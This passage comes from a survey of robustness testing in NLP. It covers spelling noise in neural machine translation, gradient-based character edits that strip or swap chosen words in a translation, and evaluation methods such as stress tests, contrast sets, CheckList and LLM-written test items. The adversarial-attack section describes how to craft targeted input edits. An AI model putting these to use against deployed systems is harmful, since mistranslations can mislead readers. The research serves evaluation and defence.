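With one wrong letter in every word, Nematus translated almost nothing correctly. Character-based systems did slightly better, but access to the letters was clearly not enough to handle the misspellings.

The natural errors lowered scores less than the swaps only because there were fewer of them. The program put a keyboard typo in every word and a swap in every word of four letters or more, but it could misspell only the words on its list. Nobody makes this many errors in ordinary writing. A later experiment with a similar system and the same German errors used more realistic rates. With about one word in ten misspelt, BLEU fell from 34.2 to 27.9, and with one in forty it fell to 32.7.

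The tests also differ in validity. Belinkov and Bisk cited an experiment in which jumbled letters slowed readers by only 11%, which supports using letter swaps as a test. They had no such evidence for full scrambles and included them for completeness. Few people could recover "noise" from "iones", so a score near zero on full scrambles is weak evidence of oversensitivity. Some of the natural errors are also questionable, because many of the French corrections fix a wrong homophone or verb form, and a program that inserts such an error into a new sentence can change its meaning.

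One possible remedy is to correct the spelling before translating. Belinkov and Bisk ran texts with natural errors through Google Translate, both as written and after accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker for every mistake it found.

| Source language | No errors | Natural errors | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
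| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Correction recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, but it made the Czech results slightly worse. The spell-checker often offered many possible Czech word forms, and choosing the right one requires knowing the grammar of the sentence.

### Training on noise

Belinkov and Bisk tried two ways to make the systems more robust. One was to represent each word by the average of its letters' vectors. Averaging ignores letter order, so scrambling a word doesn't change its representation. This system scored 27.53 on German whether or not the words were scrambled, about seven points below charCNN's score on clean text. It scored only 3.34 on keyboard typos, because a new letter changes the average.

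The other was to train charCNN on misspelt text. These are its German BLEU scores after different kinds of training.

| Noise in training | No noise | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard typo | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
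| Natural errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Full scramble and keyboard typo | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Full scramble, keyboard typo and natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Each system became almost unaffected by the type of noise it had trained on but still handled most other types poorly. Only training on full scrambles also protected against another type, swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling. Jia and Liang had found the same problem when BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

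The filters inside charCNN suggest why the protection was so narrow. In the system trained on full scrambles, the weights within each filter were nearly uniform, so each filter roughly averages the letters it covers. The network had learned to ignore letter order, which doesn't help when a letter is wrong. Training on typos and natural errors produced much more varied filters. Training on all three kinds of noise produced filters in between, and this system handled everything reasonably well, though it scored 3.5 points lower on clean text.

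The score of 34.59 after training on natural errors is weak evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar misspellings, because the training and test errors came from the same list. The program replaced every listed word in the training text, so the system seldom encountered the correct spellings. It scored nine points higher on misspelt text than on clean text, probably because it had learned the listed misspellings as ordinary vocabulary.

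Synthetic noise is easy to make, but training on it did little to prepare the system for real mistakes in this experiment. Even scrambles and typos together raised the score on natural errors only from 14.02 to 15.59. Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% followed the sound of the word ("Trozdem" for "trotzdem") and 32% left out a letter ("erfaren" for "erfahren"), neither of which their four types of synthetic noise reproduce.

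### Synthetic noise that does help

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues got a much better result by adding the missing kinds of error. Their program left 60% of the training words unchanged and made one random change to each of the others: a deleted letter ("whle" for "whale"), an inserted one ("wxhale"), a substituted one ("whalz") or a swap ("wahle"). It made new errors on each pass through the data. The test used the same lists of natural errors as before, which were not used in training.

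On text with as many natural errors as the lists allowed, German BLEU rose from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss the errors had caused. French rose from 11.48 to 19.43 and Czech from 16.64 to 18.91. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

Karpukhin and colleagues then varied the German training mix to find out which errors mattered.

| Kind of error | BLEU when used alone | BLEU when left out of the mix |
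|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Without deletions, about three-quarters of the benefit disappeared. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's count of missing letters. Karpukhin and colleagues suggested that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, so the filters must learn to handle shifts that swaps and substitutions never cause. The low level of noise may also have helped, since Belinkov and Bisk had altered nearly every word.

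Noisy training helps a lot only when the text is heavily misspelt. With 2.4% of the German words misspelt, it raised BLEU by 0.2, but it lowered BLEU by 0.7 on clean text. It also made no real difference on Reddit posts, where one direction between English and French gained half a point and the other lost half a point. Such posts contain fewer spelling mistakes than one might expect. They are hard to translate because of slang, new names, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", and training on text with random letters deleted doesn't prepare a system for those.

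### Searching for the most damaging letter

The program makes all of these spelling errors without any information about how the system will respond to them. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) gave the adversary white-box access to a charCNN system so that it could search for the most damaging edits.

Trying out every possible edit would be slow. A sentence of 100 characters in a 30-letter alphabet allows 2,900 single substitutions, and each would need its own run of the system. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimated all of them at once from the gradient. The system receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the place of that letter in the alphabet. Let $x_{ij}$ be the list for letter $j$ of word $i$, and let $J$ be the loss, which is higher when the system gives the correct translation a lower probability.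 Changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ turns the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

If the derivative is 0.2 for the current letter and 0.9 for a candidate, the estimated damage from substituting the candidate is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The adversary picks the substitution with the highest estimated damage anywhere in the sentence. One run of the system and one backward pass compute the derivatives needed to score every candidate. Insertions, deletions and swaps are treated as several substitutions made together.

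The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is only roughly true for a jump from one letter to another. On the German test set, its ranking of edits correlated at 0.61 with the ranking by true damage. That is good enough to choose promising edits but not to predict how much harm each will do.

When the only aim was to lower BLEU, choosing edits by gradient did little more than choosing them at random. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested both methods by making one edit in each German word. The unaltered text scored about 32 BLEU.

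| Edit | Random | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 6.87 | 4.50 |
| Insertion | 4.31 | 3.91 |
| Deletion | 5.73 | 5.63 |
| Swap | 4.74 | 4.94 |

Random edits to every word had already ruined the translation, so there was almost nothing left for a cleverer adversary to destroy.

The difference between gradient search and random editing shows when an attack has a specific goal. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a man after Facebook's system translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". Ebrahimi and colleagues argued that a mistake like this is far worse than gibberish, and tested attacks meant to remove one chosen word from the translation. In successful attacks in German, gradient search needed 1.9 character changes on average and random editing needed 6.5. Gradient search also ran the translation system about a quarter as often, but computing and sorting the gradients used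 up most of the time saved.

Replacing the chosen word with another was harder. Changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation. Such attacks worked best when the new word was the system's second choice, and their success rate was less than a tenth as high when it was the hundredth.

Gradient edits are also useful in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained one German system on random edits of the four kinds and another on gradient edits. Using gradient edits made training about three times as slow. On natural errors, the system trained without edits scored 17.24, the one trained on random edits 20.22 and the one trained on gradient edits 21.72. Training on random edits had lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points, but training on gradient edits did not lower it, perhaps because that training also included the clean sentences.

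The two systems scored 10.79 and 26.51 against gradient edits. This comparison favors the second system, since Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the first on text that already contained random errors. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that training on random errors gives little protection against an adversary who searches for harmful edits. The best all-round system was trained half on gradient edits and half on natural errors and scrambles.

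### Does the source still mean the same?

One of these attacks changed the German word "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" so that the system would translate it as "throwaway" instead of "competition". No German reader could recover the original word from that string. Ebrahimi and colleagues forbade edits that produce another known word, because if "Nacht" (night) becomes "nackt" (naked), a system is right to translate it as "nude". They did not check whether people could still read the edited text.

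Michel and colleagues proposed their test for this problem. An edit should preserve the meaning of the source but destroy the meaning of the translation, so it passes only if the similarity between the original and edited sources plus the relative drop in the translation's score is greater than 1.

In one example, the edit changes "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" to "Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès". The two sentences have a chrF similarity of 0.809. The system translated the original sentence poorly but completely. After the edit, it produced little more than the untranslated words "de plus", a relative fall of 0.841 in translation quality. The two scores add up to 1.65, so the attack succeeds easily.

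In another example, "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The source similarity is 0.545 and the fall is 0, so the attack fails with a total of 0.54. Both the similarity and the fall are doubtful. A French reader would hardly stumble over the edited sentence, but the similarity is low because two swaps change a large part of such a short text. The translation also lost the month, yet its chrF score did not fall because the reference happens to begin with "This is".

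Michel and colleagues also measured how closely automatic scores agree with human judgment. People rated the similarity in meaning of 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows how three automatic measures correlate with these ratings. METEOR matches words as BLEU does but also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word.

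| Language | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF agreed best with people in both languages, although its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be reliable. For sources edited only by swapping letters, its correlation was just 0.383. It is therefore a reasonable way to compare kinds of attack but a poor judge of any single misspelling.

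With this measure, Michel and colleagues compared attacks that changed up to three words in a sentence. One attack chose replacement words by the gradient alone. It damaged the output most, but it also changed the source so much that its average total for one French-English system was 1.00. Another attack only swapped letters within a word, and only when the result was not a known word. It did slightly less damage but kept the source much closer to the original, for a total of 1.10. Letter swaps were the only kind of edit that exceeded 1 for every system and language. Part of their advantage may come from chrF, which gives a swapped word credit for the letters it keeps and a synonym almost none. When measured with METEOR, replacing words with related ones preserved the source better than letter swaps did for Czech and German.

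Whether an edit preserves the meaning of the source also matters in training. Michel and colleagues trained one system only on sentences with swapped letters. Its chrF on clean French text fell only from 55.7 to 55.6, and the damage from new swaps fell by a third. Training on unrestricted replacements lowered the clean score to 53.4 and made the system slightly more vulnerable to swaps. The replacements had often changed the meaning of the source, so the system was learning to produce translations that no longer matched it.

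### From brittle systems to language models

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that the biggest translation models were largely no longer brittle to noise, although the open ones among them had no special training against it. Most of the other work on this problem assumed that systems would stay brittle without such training.

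Peters and Martins compared four systems. OPUS is a family of small networks, each trained for one language pair. NLLB is a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model that covers 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI. A program added a spelling error to between 10% and 100% of the words, and Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to the fall in COMET score. The slope estimates how many points, out of about 100, a system would lose if every word had an error. These are the results for German to English.

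| System | COMET on clean text | Swap | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.2 | −65.8 | −54.2 | −35.2 | −64.5 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | −18.2 | −16.5 | −4.0 | −20.2 |
| Tower | 89.6 | −28.5 | −19.3 | −4.1 | −29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −1.4 | −9.2 |

The best and worst systems are 1.4 points apart on clean text, but more than 60 points apart when every word contains a swap. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this difference, which is one of the largest between these systems.

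It isn't clear what made the difference. Size and the number of languages can't be the whole explanation. Peters and Martins tested two other multilingual models of nearly the same size. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB performed well, but M2M, with 1.2 billion, did almost as badly as OPUS. Part of the problem is how systems split words. A typo in every English word raised the average number of pieces per word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS, and many of those pieces were rare in its training data. But GPT-3.5's average also rose, from 1.24 to 2.23, and it still handled the typos. Language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, where misspellings are common, and this may have made them better at handling errors.

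GPT-3.5 was weak on Korean, where swapped keystrokes lowered its score by about 21 points. Robustness can also make errors harder for readers to notice. On noisy French, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English even as their translations became less accurate.

Spelling noise in real posts also lowers translation scores, though the differences are smaller. Peters and Martins translated tweets and manually cleaned-up versions of them, and scored both sets of translations with COMETKiwi. From English to German, OPUS scored 6.5 points lower on the original tweets than on the cleaned-up ones, and GPT-3.5 scored 1.2 points lower. Only about 7% of the English words differed between the two versions.

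Whether spelling correction helps depends on the translation system and on how many errors the text contains. A neural spelling corrector recovered more than 40 COMET points for OPUS when at least half of the English words had errors, but it did slight harm for GPT-3.5. On Reddit posts, correction lowered the average score of each of the four systems by at least a point. The corrector improved 29% of Tower's translations and made 35% worse, and its harm outweighed its benefits in text that had few spelling mistakes.

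Smaller language models still perform worse when the input is very noisy. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters on translation and other tasks. It added typos with MulTypo, a program that imitates how people type. MulTypo takes wrong letters from neighbouring keys on each language's keyboard, swaps two letters only if different hands type them, changes long words more often and never alters a word's first letter. English readers judged 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when a program made the same kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard.

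They compared these typos with WikiTypo, a modern counterpart of Belinkov and Bisk's lists. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, collected WikiTypo from Wikipedia in five languages for tasks other than translation. The table gives the translation scores of one model, Gemma 3 4B, at three error rates.

| Source of the errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
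|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia (WikiTypo) | 35.2 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| Imitation of typing (MulTypo) | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

The source of the errors hardly matters at an error rate of 10%, which is already careless typing, but it matters a great deal at 70%, where random edits exaggerate the damage typing slips would do. Scores for the Wikipedia errors are low partly because WikiTypo also contains edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, and a model loses points for translating the new word faithfully.

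Across all the tasks, a 10% error rate lowered the average score of the smallest Gemma model by 9.9% and that of the largest by 3.7%. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but did not make them more robust, and neither did adding more examples to the prompt. Scores fell less for translation out of English than for translation into it.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. GPT-3.5, which dates from 2023, was already robust to misspellings in European languages, so developers can probably learn little about today's strongest systems by testing them with random typos. Robustness to edits found by search is less clear, because outsiders cannot access the gradients of the leading commercial models, and Peters and Martins measured robustness only to random errors.

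For social media text, the harder problem now is deciding what counts as a correct translation. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the instructions given to human translators for four collections of such text. It identifies twelve kinds of non-standard language and five ways a translator can handle them: normalise, copy, transfer, omit or censor. If an English post says that a film was "sooo good", one translator may write plain French and another may stretch a French word to match. A system that writes plain French will lose points against a reference with the stretched word, even though its translation has the right meaning.

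## Stress tests, contrast sets and CheckList

Negation, numbers and the order of events are harder to test automatically than spelling, because changing them often changes the correct answer. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of researchers looked for ways to test such features one at a time, as hand-written test sets do, but with many more examples.

### From an error analysis to six tests

Naik and colleagues worked on natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Random guessing scores about 33%.

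Naik and colleagues first took 100 mistakes that one of the best systems of the time had made on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs from several genres, and sorted them by probable cause. In 29%, the system had apparently relied on word overlap, choosing entailment when the sentences shared many words or neutral when they shared few. Negation words accounted for 13% of the errors, antonyms for 5%, numbers for 4%, a premise much longer than the hypothesis for 3%, and bad spelling or grammar for 3%. The researchers then wrote programs to test these six weaknesses. They made no tests for the remaining errors, more than 40%, which required knowledge of the world, were ambiguous even to people or had no visible cause.

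The table gives accuracy in percent for the system they had analysed and for the best of six systems on each test.

| Test | What the program does | Analysed system | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | nothing | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Antonyms | Turns "I love the Cinderella story" into "I hate the Cinderella story" | 15.1 | 36.4 |
| Numbers | Changes a quantity or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2 | 31.3 |
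| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5 | 52.4 |
| Length | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2 | 63.7 |
| Spelling | Puts one typo in the hypothesis | 51.1 | 68.3 |

The phrase "and true is true" is a tautology, a statement that can't be false. If a premise $p$ entails a hypothesis $h$, it also entails $h$ joined to a tautology:

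$$(p \Rightarrow h) \;\Rightarrow\; (p \Rightarrow h \wedge \text{True})$$

The same holds for contradictory and neutral pairs, so the program can add the phrase to every pair and keep the existing label. Although the English is odd, people's labels agreed with the original ones for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, which is about the usual level for MultiNLI.

The number test uses sentences from algebra problems. If the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, the program can produce an entailed hypothesis ("less than 750 pounds") or a contradictory one ("more than 350 pounds"). Swapping the two sentences of the entailed pair gives a neutral one, because a person with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. These rules produced 7,596 pairs from 2,500 premises.

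Three people checked 100 number pairs and 100 antonym pairs. At least two of them agreed with the program's label for 91% of the number pairs and 86% of the antonym pairs. Antonym substitution fails in conversational sentences such as "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", where replacing "yes" with "no" doesn't clearly produce a contradiction. But label errors can't explain why the best score on antonyms was only 36.4%.

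### What the stress tests isolated

Naik and colleagues argued that distractors like AddSent's don't separate phenomena and don't carry over to natural language inference, where an added sentence can change the correct label. They also objected that manual sets have too few examples of each phenomenon. FraCaS, a manual set from 1996, restricts each item to a single phenomenon but is small. SICK is larger, but several phenomena can occur in the same item.

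The complaint about manual sets is fair, since the subcategories of the English-French challenge set are tiny. But the stress tests did not separate phenomena very well either.

The negation test is the clearest case. The systems wrongly chose "neutral" more often than on the original pairs, but did not wrongly choose "contradiction" more often. If the word "not" had misled them, wrong choices of "contradiction" should have increased. Naik and colleagues concluded that most of the harm came from the extra words, which made the two sentences less alike. Their accuracy figures support this. The six systems lost an average of 23 points when the program added "and false is not true" and 17 points when it added "and true is true", which contains no negation. The difference of about six points could be due to negation, but the phrases also differ in length.

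Word overlap probably explains most of the antonym and number failures too. The program changes only a word or a number, so the two sentences remain almost identical, and the systems labeled them "entailment". This mistake made up about 86% of the errors on antonyms and 78% of the errors that the best and worst systems shared on numbers. Every correct answer in the antonym test is "contradiction", so a system that always gave that answer would get a perfect score without being able to recognize antonyms. The low scores are good evidence that these systems relied on word overlap, but much weaker evidence of how well they could handle negation or arithmetic.

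A system can fail a stress test because of its training data or its design. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) note in *Beyond Leaderboards* that a stress test with its own training examples can help show which is the cause. Naik and colleagues tried this by adding the phrase "and false is not true" to a copy of every training pair. A simple neural network trained on both versions scored 68.9% on the negation test, up from 51.4%. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", it scored 49.0%, which showed that it had only learned to ignore the first phrase. After the same training, the system from the error analysis scored about 49% with either phrase, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 74.2% to 66.6%.

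### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to items from existing test sets, usually so that the correct answer changed. In most cases, the experts were the people who had created the original dataset. A shortcut that worked on the original item should then give a wrong answer on the edited one. For example, questions in the DROP dataset often ask which of two events happened first, and it is usually the one that the passage mentions first. An expert can reverse the answer by swapping the dates and leaving the rest of the passage alone.

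BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, has a passage about the American athlete Deion Sanders, who "participated in the 1992 World Series with the Braves". The answer to the original question, "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?", is no. The expert changed "win" to "play in", which makes the answer yes. A system that gives the same answer to both questions has 50% accuracy on the pair, even though it fails to account for the change in wording that reverses the answer.

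Gardner and colleagues therefore also measured consistency, which gives credit only when the system gets every item in a set right. If $C_1, \dots, C_M$ are the sets, each including its original item, and $f(x)$ is the system's answer to item $x$, whose correct answer is $y$, then

$$\text{Consistency}(f) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \; \prod_{(x, y) \in C_j} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a single mistake makes the product zero. The system that misses the difference between "win" and "play in" gets no credit. For DROP, Quoref and ROPES, an F1 above 0.8 counts as correct.

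For each of the five question-answering datasets, the table shows the results of a system that was among the best at the time. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and accuracy for BoolQ.

| Dataset | What it tests | Edited items | Hours of work | Original | Edited | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, sorting, arithmetic | 947 | 16 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
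| Quoref | What pronouns and similar words refer to | 700 | 35 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new case | 974 | 65 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 339 | 16 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 | 12 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Each ROPES set has one original and one edited item. The system got 47.7% of the originals right but got both items right in only 17.6% of the sets, so after answering an original correctly it failed the edited version more than 60% of the time. Consistency isn't comparable between datasets because larger sets offer more chances to fail, and a BoolQ set has almost five edited questions on average.

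The edited items may also be harder for people. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 original items from each of four datasets, along with one edited version of each item, and nobody answered items they had written. On ROPES, people scored 76.0 on the originals and 73.0 on the edited versions. On Quoref, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, a drop nearly half as large as the system's. The other two were not question-answering datasets, so there is no human comparison for DROP or MC-TACO, where the systems lost the most.

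Some of the expert labels are doubtful. One of the three BoolQ examples in the paper's appendix changes a question about the film *The Fate of the Furious* to ask whether it is "the first of multiple movies". The label is "yes", but the passage mentions plans for a ninth and a tenth film, which suggests this one is the eighth.

Contrast sets can still show which phenomena a system handles badly if the experts record the purpose of each edit. Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the DROP edits into three kinds. The system scored 67.5 F1 when the edit added a reasoning step, 53.2 when it reversed part of the meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest") and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. The low score on event order is consistent with the suspicion that the system had been relying on the order in which the passage mentions events.

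Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process so that the contrast sets wouldn't be biased towards one system's quirks. They also advised against automating the edits, arguing that a program that could reliably change the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. Experts could write about 1,000 items in a week or so for most datasets, which is far more than in a typical challenge set but far fewer than a program can produce. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that a good score on so few edits doesn't prove that a system has mastered the task.

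### CheckList

CheckList helps people design tests and automates the repetitive writing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took the idea from software engineering, where developers test each function of a program separately. The user fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events and robustness to typos, and whose columns are three types of test.

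- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple questions with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same.
- A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they can be scored without the correct answer. In these terms, AddSent is an invariance test, and Burlot and Yvon's paired source sentences are directional tests.

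Most minimum functionality tests come from templates. A user writes "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is" and supplies lists of names and professions, and the software produces every combination. A language model can suggest more words for a blank. Ribeiro and colleagues applied such tests to BERT, a pretrained language model, after training it on SQuAD, where it scored 93.2 F1.

| Type | Passage and question, or change | Failure rate |
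|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "Victoria is younger than Dylan." Who is less young? | 20.0% |
| Minimum functionality | "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." Who is a writer? | 67.5% |
| Minimum functionality | "Logan became a farmer before Danielle did." Who became a farmer last? | 82.9% |
| Minimum functionality | "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." Who is not an actor? | 100% |
| Invariance | A typo in the question ("duty" becomes "udty") | 11.6% |
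| Invariance | An irrelevant sentence added to the passage | 9.8% |

The paper has no directional tests for SQuAD, but it has some for detecting duplicate questions. For example, two questions about what India thinks of Donald Trump are duplicates, but they stop being duplicates if one is changed to ask about John Green. BERT failed 35.1% of tests of this kind.

A child could answer most of the template questions, so the failures are striking in a system with such a high SQuAD score. However, the passages look nothing like the Wikipedia paragraphs BERT had trained on, and some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar format. In one case, the correct answer was "Abigail", but BERT continued past the name and answered "Abigail were journalists, but there was a change in Abigail".

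Failure rates also depend on the words in the lists. In passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is", BERT wrongly chose the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the roles were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed for "secretary", where it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. Since the sentence structure is the same in all these cases, a single failure rate for negation would combine difficulty with "not" and gender stereotypes about jobs. Templates make this problem easy to find because the user can change one list and keep everything else the same.

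In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, eighteen people with experience in language processing each had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. They were split into three equal groups: one worked without help, one had the list of capabilities, and one had both the list and the template software.

| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
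|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one serious bug per person, a difference too small to be reliable with six people in a group. Testing many phenomena apparently helped people find bugs more than having many examples of each. The participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, but a new rater's totals were almost the same. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment analysis system (which judges whether a text is positive or negative) found many bugs that they had missed in their own extensive testing.

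Three members of the group had published a related method, semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), in 2018. A program searches for paraphrase rules that change a model's answers, and people approve the ones that preserve the meaning. Approving a rule takes much less work than checking every question it can rewrite, but some of the rewritten questions may still be bad.

### Invariance tests on language models

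In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a smaller open model. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering term for checking how outputs change when inputs change. They collected 191 rules for such tests from 44 papers and implemented 36, including typos, paraphrases, added sentences and negation. The models failed 18% of the tests on average and 12% of those based on questions from a later version of SQuAD.

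Many of these failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 937 by hand, and their figures imply that the model had done nothing wrong in at least 40%. Most false alarms came from the ambiguity of language. A supposedly equivalent input can have a slightly different meaning, and a program also has to determine whether two differently worded answers agree. Having a language model rewrite the inputs did not solve the problem. Ordinary tests with known answers also found more faults, since an invariance test can't detect when a model gives the same wrong answer twice.

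A real failure can be hard to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, points out that a failed software test leads the developer to a particular piece of code, while the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

### Contrast sets and templates written by language models

Gardner and colleagues' objection to automatic edits is somewhat weaker now that language models can do many of the tasks they would be writing tests for. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit inference pairs from SNLI, an older dataset similar to MultiNLI. The model wrote 3,000 items in 90 minutes. One person would have written 30 in that time, at the three minutes per item that Gardner and colleagues reported for a similar dataset.

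But checking took two of those three minutes, because two people each needed a minute to decide on the correct label. Lin hand-checked only a tenth of the new items and judged them good, but did not report how many labels were right. A small model's accuracy fell from 89.0% on the ordinary test to 83.2% on the new one. If about 6% of the new labels were wrong, that alone could explain the drop.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, measured how often such edits change the label. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edited texts from three datasets using two methods, and 90 native English speakers labelled samples of the results. According to these readers, the edits changed the label in all of the SNLI samples, 62% to 87% of the news articles (where the label is the topic) and 42% to 73% of the film reviews (where it is positive or negative). Each range covers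 ten combinations of model and method, with 45 texts for each. The largest model had the lowest rate on film reviews. Any change of label counted, so the SNLI result doesn't show that the new labels were the intended ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the readers with other models. Even the best model's estimate of how many labels had changed differed from the readers' by an average of 23 points. Models from a different family than the writer, with no extra training on the dataset, tended to come closest.

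Automatically generated items can be much more accurate when each has a narrow purpose. *CxMP* (2026) tests nine English sentence constructions with 896 such items, each asking which of two continuations is more plausible. At least two of three native speakers chose the intended answer for 96.7% of them. For the conative construction, as in "she kicked at the ball", the figure was only 67.9%, so a model's failures on those items may mean little.

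Language models can also write CheckList templates. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B to write them for sentiment analysis and for judging whether two texts have similar meanings. Software filled in the templates and altered the results, for example by adding typos. Five small models then voted on each label. If all five agreed with it, the program discarded the item as too easy. If most disagreed, another language model rewrote the item. This procedure favours difficult items, but it also favours items with wrong labels, because good models disagree with those labels.

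After this processing, four language models had an average failure rate of 35% on sentiment analysis tests from human-written templates, compared with 20% for model-written ones. On text similarity, the failure rate was slightly higher for model-written templates, at 38% compared with 34%. Xing and colleagues suggest that model-written sentences stay closer to what language models have seen in training. Without a human check of the labels, though, a higher failure rate doesn't prove that a test is better.

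### Language models as label checkers

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether a newer model is a good replacement for the human checker. They used 348 English contrastive pairs, in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. About 20 people had judged each pair, and in 19 pairs no more than half of them chose the intended sentence. In one of these, "James is pleasant to flee from" was supposed to be better than "James is apt to flee from", but people split evenly.

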